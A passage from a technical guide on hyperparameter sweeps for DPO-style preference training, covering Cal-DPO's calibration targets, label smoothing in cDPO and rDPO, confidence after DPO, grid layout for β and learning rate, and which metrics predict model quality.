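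Xiao and colleagues prove that minimising an idealised version of this loss also minimises an upper bound on the RLHF loss. The proof uses true rewards, and replacing them with ±1/2 causes errors even when those values are correct. If two answers really have rewards of 1/2 and −1/2, the Bradley-Terry model gives a 73% preference, and calibration requires a margin of 10 nats at β = 0.1. But 27% of the labels will be reversed, and each reversed label swaps the two targets. With c = 1 and many labels for the pair, the average loss is lowest at a margin of only about 4.4 nats. In the preference term, which has no β, that margin corresponds to a 99% preference, so Cal-DPO would get both the reward scale and the preference probability wrong.

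### Results and the β ablation

The table shows some of Xiao and colleagues' results on UltraFeedback. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit formatting instructions, GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems, and ARC contains school science questions. CPO is a related method that adds a supervised term on the preferred answer.

| Model | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
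| Before preference training | 3.21 | 28.13 | 2.04 | 58.28 |
| DPO | 10.49 | 21.76 | 1.36 | 61.26 |
| SLiC | 12.45 | 33.74 | 1.38 | 55.38 |
| CPO | 13.32 | 33.06 | 2.15 | 57.00 |
| Cal-DPO | 21.72 | 34.87 | 2.42 | 63.23 |

Cal-DPO's lead on IFEval is far larger than the sampling error of about 1.8 points on the benchmark's 541 prompts. On GSM8K, DPO lost 6 points and Cal-DPO gained almost 7, but Cal-DPO's lead over SLiC and CPO is small compared with a standard error of about 1.3 points. CPO's supervised term also raises the preferred answer's probability, so much of the GSM8K gain may not depend on calibration. We can learn little from the MATH scores because they are all too close to zero.

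The gains were smaller when GPT-4 compared the models' outputs with the preferred answers in human-labelled datasets. On summaries, Cal-DPO won 59.4% of comparisons and DPO won 57.6%. On dialogue, Cal-DPO won 64.6% and DPO won 59.4%. Adding the calibration terms to IPO and SLiC also improved their results on dialogue.

Xiao and colleagues searched five values of β for Cal-DPO, from 0.001 to 0.1, but it is unclear whether they tuned the baselines equally well. They say they tuned every baseline thoroughly, but their implementation details don't list the baselines' grids. They also give a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. If DPO used the same rate, that was about 17 times the best rate Gorbatovski and colleagues found for DPO on Mistral 7B, the model Zephyr is built on. Such a high rate could explain part of DPO's loss on GSM8K. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both methods, Cal-DPO had no general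 advantage over DPO.

In an ablation on four tasks, Xiao and colleagues found that a small β usually improved Cal-DPO's results, while a large β kept the policy near the reference and hurt performance. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.001 moves the targets from ±5 to ±500 nats, so results tended to improve as the targets moved further away. This is odd because the method is supposed to work by reaching its targets.

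### What the tuned values imply

This argument is derived from the loss and the published settings, and nobody seems to have tested it directly. At β = 0.0003, the best value in three of Gorbatovski and colleagues' six setups, the preferred answer's target is about 1,667 nats.

Most answers can't reach that target. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so r_w can't exceed the size of the reference log-probability, which is 60 nats for the preferred answer in the worked pair. At 1.5 nats per token, an answer would need more than 1,100 tokens to reach the target, and the policy would have to produce that exact answer nearly every time. For summaries the best β was 0.00003, which makes the target 16,667 nats.

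Multiplying out the two squares shows what such a distant target does. Apart from a constant, the calibration term equals

c(r_w² + r_l²) − (c/β)Δ.

The −(c/β)Δ part pushes the margin up with constant strength c/β. The squared part pulls both log-ratios back towards zero, but it is weak while they are small compared with 1/(2β). At c = 1 and β = 0.0003, the constant push is about 3,333, while the preference term's slope is 1/2 at the start and never exceeds 1.

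The next table applies the calibration term to the worked pair, where r_w is −2 and r_l is −9, with c = 1.

| β | Targets (nats) | Push at the start, c/β | Push on preferred answer | Push on rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±5 | 10 | 14 up | 8 up |
| 0.01 | ±50 | 100 | 104 up | 82 down |
| 0.001 | ±500 | 1,000 | 1,004 up | 982 down |
| 0.0003 | ±1,667 | 3,333 | 3,337 up | 3,315 down |

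At β = 0.1, the term works as a calibration by raising the probability of both the preferred answer and the rejected answer, which has fallen below its target. At β = 0.0003, it pushes the two answers apart with almost equal force, as DPO does, so the preferred answer gets little of the extra protection that the term was added to provide.

At the first training step, every log-ratio is zero, so the Cal-DPO gradient points in exactly the same direction as the DPO gradient for any c and β. The directions diverge only when the log-ratios reach a noticeable fraction of 1/(2β). With targets this far away, the learning rate and the length of the run are the main limits on the margin, as in the IPO chat runs.

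This is hard to reconcile with Xiao and colleagues' training curves, where the preferred answers' log-ratios rose under Cal-DPO. Those runs may have used one of the larger values of β. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Antigen-specific Antibody Multi-modal Foundation Model for Functional Antibody Design*, found something similar in an antibody-design model. With DPO, both sequences in a pair lost probability, while with Cal-DPO the preferred sequence's probability stayed fairly stable. They write the calibration weight explicitly but set it to 1 and don't vary it.

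The target's meaning also depends on the quantity it is compared with. Shi and colleagues average log-probabilities over tokens, so 1/(2β) is a target per token. A model that assigned equal probability to each of 20 amino acids could gain at most log 20, or about 3 nats per token, so it could not reach the target if β were below about 0.17. The formula for the calibration term in their appendix uses log σ(βr) in place of r. Because log σ(βr) is never positive, it cannot reach a positive target, so the code is a safer guide than the formula.

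#### Why c and β are hard to tell apart

Far from the target, c and β affect training only through c/β. A run with c = 1 and β = 0.0003 should behave much like one with c = 0.1 and β = 0.00003. Reducing c to 0.1 at β = 0.0003 would still leave the preference term with little influence, because the constant push would be 333. The two terms become comparable only when c is about as small as β.

Gradient clipping then also removes most of the effect of c/β, as it probably did for IPO. If the margin's gradient were about as large as in Kruzhilov's model, the calibration term would produce a gradient norm of about 830,000. Gorbatovski and colleagues' clipping would scale nearly every batch's gradient down to a norm of 2 before it reached Adam, whatever the values of c and β.

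If this is right, all sufficiently small values of β should produce nearly the same model, and the differences in Cal-DPO's best β between setups may be mostly due to chance. Gorbatovski and colleagues evidently expected otherwise, since they added β = 0.00001 and 0.00003 to some grids to reach the extremes of the trade-off between KL and quality. Two training runs with the same seed and learning rate, one at β = 0.0003 and one at 0.00003, would test this with little compute.

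For the term to calibrate, β should be chosen so that 1/(2β) falls within the range of log-ratios that training reaches, perhaps tens of nats. At β = 0.01 the targets are ±50 nats, and the two terms start with equal slopes when c is 0.005. At this β, a sweep of c from 0.1 to 10 would therefore miss the region where the balance between the terms changes.

### Label smoothing

Conservative DPO (cDPO) deals with preference calibration instead. It assumes that each label is wrong with probability ε. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) credits the method to Mitchell and gives its loss, which in this notation is

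−(1 − ε)·log σ(βΔ) − ε·log σ(−βΔ).

The slope with respect to Δ is β(σ(βΔ) − (1 − ε)). It reaches zero when σ(βΔ) = 1 − ε, so the optimal margin is

Δ = (1/β)·log((1 − ε)/ε).

At ε = β = 0.1, the cDPO loss for a pair whose labels all agree is minimised when the difference between the chosen and rejected log-ratios is 22 nats, whereas plain DPO sets no limit on this difference. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) describes cDPO as optimising to a fixed distance from the reference model, but cDPO fixes only the difference between the log-ratios.

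*C2-DPO* (2025) treats these losses as classifiers. DPO has hard labels of 1 and 0, while cDPO and IPO have soft labels, which keep their targets finite. IPO's labels are 0.62 and 0.38, so setting ε to 0.38 in cDPO gives the same target as IPO, 1/(2β). Beyond that target, the pull back never exceeds βε in cDPO, whereas in IPO it grows with the distance.

Robust DPO (rDPO) also uses an assumed error rate ε, but for a different purpose. As *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) explains, cDPO softens the labels, while rDPO reweights the loss to cancel the effect of wrong ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rDPO loss as

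[(1 − ε)·L(y_w, y_l) − ε·L(y_l, y_w)]/(1 − 2ε),

where L is the DPO loss with the answer listed first treated as the preferred one. The table compares the slopes at β = ε = 0.1. As before, a negative slope widens the margin.

| Loss | Slope at 0 nats | At 22 nats | At 50 nats | Best Δ if 73% of labels favour y_w | Best Δ if all do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.050 | −0.010 | −0.001 | 10 | No limit |
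| cDPO | −0.040 | 0 | +0.009 | 7.8 | 22 |
| rDPO | −0.063 | −0.022 | −0.013 | 13 | No limit |

Raising ε makes cDPO more cautious and rDPO more aggressive, so copying an ε from one method to the other could have the opposite of the intended effect. An rDPO pair never saturates, because its slope levels off at −0.0125 rather than at zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests that real error rates mostly lie between 0.05 and 0.2. In cDPO at β = 0.1, those values correspond to targets of 29 and 14 nats.

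ε has a weaker effect on cDPO's target than β does. Reducing ε tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01, only about doubles the target, while reducing β tenfold multiplies it by ten. The target also matters little if training never gets near it. In Kruzhilov's DPO sweep, the mean margin at β = 0.01 was 75 nats, a third of the 220-nat target that ε = 0.1 would set. Early in such a run, smoothing mostly multiplies the gradient by 1 − 2ε, and AdamW cancels that factor. At β = 0.3 the mean margin was 12 nats, already past the target of 7.3, so smoothing would have restrained many pairs.

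Published sweeps of ε seem to be rare. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) compares rDPO with DPO on labels that were randomly flipped to protect raters' privacy. At the strictest privacy setting, the win rates were 59.0 ± 4.7% for rDPO and 55.4 ± 1.1% for DPO, a difference smaller than rDPO's margin of error. rDPO also beat DPO when about 27% of labels were flipped without any privacy requirement, and the paper likens this gain to label smoothing. Neither comparison shows which ε works best.

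### Confidence after DPO

A model can predict raters' preferences well and still be overconfident about its answers. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same 35,000 examples and tested it on seven benchmark tasks. For classification, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. For open-ended questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

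The table gives averages over the seven tasks. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bins. AUROC is the probability that a correct answer gets higher confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.18 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
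| DPO, β = 0.05 | 81.28 | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| GRPO | 80.58 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.00 | 0.034 | 0.879 |

DPO worsened AUROC but improved calibration error, so the abstract's claim that DPO degraded the reliability of the model's confidence is true only of AUROC. Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to higher accuracy, since a model that is nearly always certain has a smaller calibration error when it is right more often. This explanation fits the classification tasks but not TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where accuracy fell by about a point and calibration error still dropped from 0.255 to 0.172.

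The DPO model remained badly overconfident. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, nine of the ten bins had an average confidence of 1.000, while their accuracy ranged from 76% to 96%. The starting model, which its developers had already trained with reinforcement learning, was similarly overconfident, so DPO didn't create the problem here. For the mathematics and trivia questions, the rejected answer in each preference pair was an empty string, from which the model can learn little about telling right answers from wrong ones. Ordinary chat pairs might affect confidence differently.

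The DPO formula suggests that β also affects confidence. Suppose a question has two possible labels, the first is correct for 73% of similar questions, and the reference policy has no preference between them. At β = 0.05, DPO's optimal margin is 20 nats, a confidence above 99.9999%. At β = 1 it is 1 nat, and the confidence is 73%, which matches the labels. With a smaller β, the optimal policy is therefore more confident than the labels justify. Label smoothing wouldn't fix this at β = 0.05, because even with ε = 0.1 the target margin for a pair with unanimous labels is 44 nats. Xie and colleagues tested only one β, so it is still unknown whether a larger one would reduce overconfidence in practice. They recommend a short round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, using correct answers that the model itself has generated.

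## Laying out the grid

The layout of a sweep depends on its purpose. A developer who only wants a good model can search adaptively, dropping poor regions early and spending the remaining runs near the best score. Mapping a method's sensitivity to β takes an evenly spaced grid that includes bad settings, which an adaptive search would mostly skip. Comparing methods takes a separate grid for each one, with equal tuning budgets. The steps are otherwise much the same:

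1. Choose a range of β for the loss, after checking whether the code sums or averages log-probabilities.
2. Space the values by a constant factor.
3. Cross them with at least three learning rates.
4. Fix the length of training, or treat it as another coefficient to sweep.
5. Run every combination once, and extend the grid if the best one lies on its edge.
6. Repeat the best few settings with new seeds.

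### Ranges and spacing

The first values in this table are suggestions based on the published optima beside them.

| Loss | First values of β | Best values in published sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, summed over tokens | 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 | 0.003 to 0.1, but 5 with very noisy labels |
| DPO, averaged over tokens | 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 1 to 3, with an added penalty |
| IPO, original form | 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.001 to 0.05 |
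| SimPO | 0.5, 1.5, 5, 15 | 0.3 to 3 on chat and summaries, 20 on mathematics |
| ORPO with an added β | 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 | 0.2 to 0.7 on chat and summaries, 0.001 to 0.005 on mathematics |

β needs logarithmic spacing because its effects are proportional. Going from 0.01 to 0.02 halves DPO's target margin, and so does going from 0.1 to 0.2. Values of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.1 would put four of five runs in the top half of the range and leave everything below 0.02 untested. With steps of about 3.2 (half a factor of ten), some tested value is always within a factor of 1.8 of the optimum, provided the optimum is inside the range. That is usually close enough for a first pass.

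### Why β and the learning rate must vary together

A smaller β and a higher learning rate both let the policy move further from the reference model. The best β therefore depends on the learning rate, and tuning them one at a time can miss the best combination. The win rates in this table are invented.

| β | Learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 18 | 23 | 21 |
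| 0.03 | 17 | 22 | **28** | 20 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 25 | 21 | 10 |
| 0.003 | 22 | 19 | 12 | 4 |

Suppose a developer fixes the learning rate at 10⁻⁶, sweeps β, and gets the best win rate, 25%, at β = 0.01. Sweeping the learning rate at that β gives 10⁻⁶ again, so the search stops. The optimum is 28%, but reaching it requires raising β and the learning rate together. The developer is unlikely to notice the problem, because 25% beats all four neighbours in the same row and column and isn't on an edge of the grid.

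The outcome also depends on the starting point. Tuning the learning rate first, at β = 0.1, gives 3 × 10⁻⁶, and tuning β at that rate then finds the 28% setting. A developer can't know in advance which starting point will work.

Keeping two values of β after the first stage helps here. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ the second-best value is β = 0.03, and sweeping the learning rate for both values finds the optimum in 10 runs. Keeping only the best value takes 7 runs, and the full grid takes 16.

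### How researchers have searched

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) used this two-candidate search in *Pre-DPO*. They tried seven values of β for DPO, from 0.005 to 1, at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷, then ran the two best values at four other learning rates. The next table compares their design with three others, counting only the DPO runs for one model and ignoring repeats.

| Search | β values | Learning rates | Runs | Runs in a full grid | DPO optima on an edge |
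|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 7 | 5 | 15 | 35 | Lowest β for both base models |
| Feng and Yang | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 | Lowest learning rate |
| Im and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | Lowest β for all three models |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama | 6 | 3 | 18 | 18 | Highest learning rate for both chat models |

All four searches put at least one DPO optimum on an edge, so these papers may understate what DPO can do.

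In the second stage of the Pan search, the best learning rate rose from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ and 8 × 10⁻⁷ for the two base models, where the lowest β had won. For the two instruction-tuned models, where the best β was inside the range, it stayed the same or fell slightly. We'd expect this if the base models needed to move further than β = 0.005 allowed at the original learning rate, in which case a β below the range might also have helped. But four cases are not many, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found β = 0.01 best for the same Llama 3B base model on the same preference data, with values down to 0.001 in their grid.

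Feng and Yang tuned the learning rate at β = 0.2, then tuned β at the best learning rate and got 0.2 again. A search stuck at a suboptimal combination would give the same result. β hardly matters on their two-label task, so they probably lost little, but at about seven minutes per epoch they could have quickly checked the four missing combinations.

Im and colleagues crossed β with the learning rate and chose ranges separately for each model. Mistral's learning rates ran from 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 3 × 10⁻⁷, while those for Llama and OLMo ran from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. These ranges were well placed, since the best DPO learning rate was the middle value for all three models. The β ranges were not well placed, because the best value for each model was the lowest one tested, which was 0.01 for Llama and 0.03 for the others. Testing one more value of β would have taken three more runs per model.

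The Gorbatovski grid is the most thorough of the four but has some gaps. The researchers skipped the learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO and IPO on Llama because scores were already falling as the rate dropped from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷. That was sensible for Llama, but 3 × 10⁻⁷ was the best rate for both losses on Mistral, so a trend seen on one model isn't a safe reason to drop values for another.

The best β can lie far outside the first range tried. In their summarisation runs, the original grid for ASFT went no lower than 0.05, but after they added smaller values, the best was 0.001, fifty times lower.

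Each run took three to six hours on eight A100 GPUs, or one to two GPU-days. A grid of 24 runs for one loss on one model therefore takes 24 to 48 GPU-days, which helps explain the paper's total of about 651 GPU-days.

### Opposite pulls in a molecule-editing sweep

In *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models*, Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2026) crossed four learning rates with three values of β. They were training language models to edit molecules written as text, where a good edit improves the molecule's properties but keeps most of its structure.

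The table shows their hardest task, which required improving four properties at once. The first number in each cell is the percentage of test molecules for which at least one suggested edit met every target. The second is the structural similarity between the original and edited molecules, where 1 means identical fingerprints. Before DPO, the model scored 51.8% and 0.52.

| Learning rate | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
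|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 82.0 / 0.27 | 72.6 / 0.32 | 72.2 / 0.34 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 74.4 / 0.35 | 66.4 / 0.39 | 64.6 / 0.39 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 55.2 / 0.47 | 54.4 / 0.48 | 53.6 / 0.48 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 53.2 / 0.49 | 52.6 / 0.49 | 51.2 / 0.49 |

Raising the learning rate increased success and reduced similarity, and raising β did the opposite, so their effects can partly cancel. For example, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.1 gave almost the same result as 10⁻⁵ with β = 0.5.

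β also mattered much more at high learning rates. Going from β = 0.1 to 0.5 cost 9.8 points of success at 10⁻⁵ but only 1.6 at 10⁻⁶, where the policy had barely moved and few pairs could have saturated. A β sweep at 10⁻⁶ alone would suggest that β is unimportant for this task.

This sweep shows that the ratio of learning rate to β can't quite replace the two separate coefficients. The ratio is 10⁻⁵ both at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.5 and at 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.1, yet success was 64.6% in the first case and 55.2% in the second. The learning rate had the stronger effect, as we would expect with an optimiser like AdamW.

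### What to hold constant when only β changes

A developer who can't run a full grid may want to vary only β. But changing β also changes how far the policy moves and sometimes the size of each step, so "varying only β" can mean several things.

| Held constant | Question answered | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | What happens if I change β in my current recipe? | The best β may be different at another learning rate |
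| Learning rate × β | With DPO and SGD, what does earlier or later saturation do when the first steps are equal? | Misleading with AdamW |
| Number of steps | Which β is best for this much training? | A longer run may favour another β |
| Achieved KL | Does β change what the policy learns, or only how far it moves? | Requires KL measurements at several checkpoints |

With AdamW, the learning rate alone mostly sets the step size, so most users will get a cleaner comparison by holding it constant as β varies. Keeping the product of learning rate and β constant would mean raising the learning rate tenfold whenever β falls tenfold, and both changes push the policy further from the reference model. With SGD and the original IPO loss, the ratio to hold constant is the learning rate divided by β, because the first gradient grows as β shrinks.

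Matching runs on achieved KL takes more work because the developer has to save several checkpoints from each run, measure the KL and the score at each one, and compare the scores of different β values at the same KL. If the scores agree, β was mainly controlling distance from the reference model, and a shorter run might have produced the same result. Training loss can't replace the KL measurement, because Kruzhilov found that runs with nearly identical loss curves could differ several-fold in KL.

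Other coefficients may have to change with β. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, describes a method that trains on freshly generated answers and includes an exploration term with its own weight, α. The paper's β sweep holds αβ constant to keep the term's gradient on a comparable scale, and β = 0.03 performs best of the three values. Because α changed too, this result can't be attributed to β alone. Fixing γ/β in a SimPO sweep involves the same compromise.

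#### Training length

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report for the open models of that name, takes almost the reverse approach. Its developers kept β at 5 in a length-averaged DPO loss and swept the learning rate and the number of preference pairs. Performance rose to a point that depended on the task, then fell. The final 7B reasoning model used 150,000 pairs and a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, and the 7B instruction model used 260,000 pairs and 10⁻⁶. This approach can produce a good model, since the learning rate and the amount of data also control how far the policy moves, but it can't show whether 5 was a good value of β.

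Most sweeps fix training at one epoch, which seems reasonable for a first grid. When Pan and colleagues doubled DPO training to two epochs, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.5% to 11.0% for one Llama model and fell from 36.3% to 35.2% for another. If a sweep varies the training length, each length needs its own run, because the learning rate normally decays over the planned number of steps. With linear decay and no warmup, the first half of a run accounts for 75% of the learning rate summed over all steps. The halfway checkpoint therefore has 1.5 times the summed learning rate of a complete run half as long, but it hasn't had the final steps at a low rate.

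### Cheaper approximations

The simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to start with a coarse grid and add finer steps only around the best point. This works well until the remaining differences are smaller than the noise. In the Llama 8B SimPO runs from the Gorbatovski sweep, the three best values of β scored within about 1.5 points of one another, with a standard error of about 0.8 points on each score. When the differences are that small, refining β further mostly selects runs that scored well by chance.

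Random search draws each coefficient independently from its range, on a logarithmic scale. Sixteen random runs test 16 values of β, while a four-by-four grid tests only four. This helps most when a loss has three or more coefficients and some don't matter. The chance that at least one of n random runs falls in the best 5% of the search space is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 56% for 16 runs. But no two runs share a learning rate, so the effect of β is harder to see without fitting a curve to the scores.

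Early checkpoints are useful for catching collapsed runs but risky for ranking the rest. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation sweep, dropping the weakest settings a quarter of the way through would have favoured the low-β runs, which then got worse.

Small models can show roughly where to centre the grid. In the best chat settings that Gorbatovski and colleagues list, the ratio of learning rate to β differed by at most 3.3-fold between Llama 3B and 8B for all eight losses. On mathematics, the ratio changed by up to ninefold between Qwen 7B and 14B, though hardly at all for DPO. A developer could therefore run the first grid on a 3B model, which uses a bit over a third of the compute per token, then search at least one half-decade step on each side of the 3B optimum when moving to 8B. Using the 3B optimum without further search would be harder to defend.

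#### Decoding-time realignment

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) gives a way to imitate other KL strengths without retraining. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy, in which π_opt is proportional to π_ref·e^(R/λ). Dividing π_opt by π_ref recovers e^(R/λ), apart from a constant, and raising that to a power w has the same effect as changing the KL penalty from λ to λ/w. The realigned policy is therefore proportional to

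π_ref^(1−w) · π_opt^w.

w = 0 gives the reference policy and w = 1 gives the trained one. At w = 0.5 the policy behaves as if the KL penalty had been twice as large, and at w = 2 as if it had been half as large. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and training has raised the probability of the first from 20% to 60%. The formula puts that probability at 38% for w = 0.5 and 90% for w = 2.

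Normalising this formula over all possible answers is infeasible, so in practice the method approximates it by mixing the two models' scores for each next token. Generation therefore requires running both models.

A larger problem for DPO sweeps is that the formula assumes the trained policy is already optimal for its KL penalty, and policies trained with DPO often aren't. Realignment also multiplies every margin by the same w, so the worked pair's 7 nats would become 3.5 at w = 0.5. But retraining with a different β changes which pairs saturate, and some margins would shrink much more than others.

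A developer can still use one trained model to test which way to move, by scoring it at w = 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If 0.5 scores best, the policy has probably gone too far, and the next run should use a larger β or a lower learning rate. If 1.5 scores best, a smaller β or a higher learning rate is worth trying.

### A plan for 40 runs

Suppose a developer has enough compute for 40 full DPO runs and wants one good setting for a new dataset.

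1. **Run a four-by-four grid once (16 runs).** Use β = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and four learning rates a half-decade apart. All the runs share one seed and one training length.
2. **Keep 8 runs for what the grid reveals.** If the best setting is on an edge, add one or two rows or columns beyond it, at four runs each. If it is in a corner, add one row and one column.
3. **Repeat four finalists with four new seeds each (16 runs).** Leave the first-pass scores out of their averages, because those settings became finalists partly by scoring well on that seed.

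If the first grid looked like the invented table, the best point would be β = 0.03 with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is inside the grid rather than on its edge. The developer could use four of the reserved runs to test points halfway to its diagonal neighbours, with β at 0.017 and 0.055 and learning rates of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ and 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. The other four could go to a fifth finalist. One finalist should be the recipe the developer would have used without a sweep, so that the developer can reliably measure what the tuning gained.

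Whether four seeds are enough depends on the run-to-run standard deviation and the size of the difference that matters. If the first few repeats vary widely, it would be better to drop the weakest finalists and give their remaining runs to the others.

The other two purposes call for different divisions of the same budget.

| Purpose | First grid | Range checks or extensions | Repeats with new seeds |
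|---|---|---|---|
| Find a good setting | 16 (4 β × 4 learning rates) | 8 | 16 (4 settings × 4 seeds) |
| Map sensitivity to β | 12 (4 β × 3 learning rates) | 4, before the grid | 24 (all 12 settings × 2 seeds) |
| Compare two methods | 24 (3 β × 4 learning rates for each) | 4 (2 for each) | 12 (1 setting × 6 seeds for each) |

A sensitivity map needs repeated runs at every setting, including the bad ones, because a sharp drop at one β could come from a single unlucky run. These repeats leave no compute for extending the grid afterwards, so the four range checks, at the extreme values of β and the learning rate, have to come first.

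At the speed Gorbatovski and colleagues report, 40 runs would take between 5 and 10 days on one machine with eight A100s.

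## Choosing what to measure and how to pick a setting

Training logs already record a loss, a reward accuracy and a preference margin for every run in a sweep, but all three can rank settings badly. To pick a setting, a developer needs measurements on answers that the trained models generate.

### Matching losses, different policies

The DPO loss depends only on the product of β and the margin Δ, so a margin of 100 nats at β = 0.01 gives the same loss, 0.313, as a margin of 50 nats at β = 0.02. Kruzhilov produced two such runs on UltraFeedback with SGD, halving the learning rate when β doubled. The table shows averages over four seeds after six epochs, with Qwen2.5-14B as the judge.

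| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL per token (nats) | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | 41.5 | 61.4 |
| Length-controlled win rate (%) | 48.6 | 62.4 |

One of these policies drifted about three times as far as the other and scored 14 points lower, but the loss curves don't show the difference. On HelpSteer3, a similar pair of runs at β = 0.05 and 0.1 ended with losses of 0.583 and 0.585 but a tenfold difference in KL, though this comparison used only one seed. The losses don't always match this closely. On HH-RLHF, the validation losses differed by up to 0.03 even though Kruzhilov balanced the learning rates in the same way.

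The same policy can also have different losses at different values of β. The worked pair, with its margin of 7 nats, has a loss of 0.403 at β = 0.1 and 0.659 at β = 0.01. For pairs that the model already ranks correctly, a larger β gives a lower loss from the same weights.

Scoring every run with the same β removes this artefact, but the loss still doesn't measure quality. Kruzhilov computed a validation loss from the policy's own log-probability gap, using β = 1 to score every run. On HelpSteer3, the loss was lowest for the runs trained with β = 0.0025 and 0.003, which also had the highest KL, about 1 nat per token. Choosing the run with the lowest loss would therefore have selected one of the two policies that had moved furthest from the reference model.

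The most direct test of validation loss as a selection signal is *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* by Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026). They trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with 10 to 18 combinations of β and learning rate for each. They scored every resulting model on four judged chat benchmarks and seven fixed benchmarks, such as GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

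Mahadik and colleagues measured the harm from a bad choice using normalised regret, which is 0 for the best setting in a grid and 1 for the worst. Picking the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the fixed ones. A random pick would average 0.5 if scores were spread evenly between best and worst. For the 0.6B model, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst in the grid on chat.

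### Reward accuracy and the preference margin

Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. For a given policy it doesn't depend on β, so it avoids the scaling problem. However, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between reward accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC in their summarisation sweep. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models both ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries. The relation disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss predicted win rate no better than reward accuracy did.

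Mahadik and colleagues checked accuracy again on newer models. The table gives the rank correlations of loss and accuracy with the average score over all eleven benchmarks, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. A positive value means lower loss or higher accuracy went with better results.

| Model | Loss, whole grid | Loss, within each β | Reward accuracy, within each β |
|---|---|---|---|
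| 0.6B | −0.48 | −0.67 | 0.95 |
| 1.7B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 8B | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 14B | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Accuracy ranked the settings almost perfectly for the two smallest models and was useless for the others. This is probably because the small models did best at the highest learning rates in the shared grid or above it, so any metric that rises with more training would have ranked their settings well. The larger models did best at lower rates. Each β had only a few learning rates, so single values in the table are rough, but accuracy is still unreliable for choosing a setting because it worked at 1.7B and failed at 4B.

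Margins are also hard to compare across values of β because training libraries often log βΔ instead of Δ. In Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 sweep, the mean margin was 152 nats at β = 0.0025 and 12.3 nats at β = 0.3. Multiplying by β gives 0.38 and 3.7, which reverses the order of the two runs. Even in nats, a larger margin shows only that the policy has separated the two given answers.

Those answers may have little to do with what the model writes. Suppose training raises the log-probability of a refusal from −60 to −50 nats. The refusal is now 22,000 times as likely, but the model still almost never produces that exact text, and it may open its reply with "Sure" as often as before. The training margin compares two fixed sequences, while the behaviour depends on the first tokens the model generates. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) gives this explanation for three failed attempts to make a Brazilian-Portuguese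 model refuse harmful requests with DPO.

The preferred answer's log-ratio, r_w, is sometimes a better warning sign than margin or accuracy. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO settings for customer-service agents and found the sign of r_w more informative than either. A negative value meant the model had become less likely to take a correct action than before training.

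In chat and summarisation, though, a negative r_w can be harmless. If the reference policy was fine-tuned on the preferred answers, the average of r_w is roughly −KL(π_ref‖π), which can't be positive and falls as the policy moves away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates first rose as r_w fell, then declined. r_w is worth logging, but rejecting every run with a negative value would discard good ones.

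### Estimating the achieved KL

Measuring the achieved KL takes fresh samples from the trained model, and Kruzhilov's procedure is simple enough to copy:

1. Take 256 validation prompts and use the same ones for every run.
2. Sample 8 answers to each prompt from the trained policy.
3. Compute each answer's log-probability under the policy and under the reference, and subtract.
4. Average the 2,048 differences.

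The sampling should use temperature 1 and not truncate unlikely tokens. Otherwise the answers come from a different distribution, and the average no longer estimates the policy's KL.

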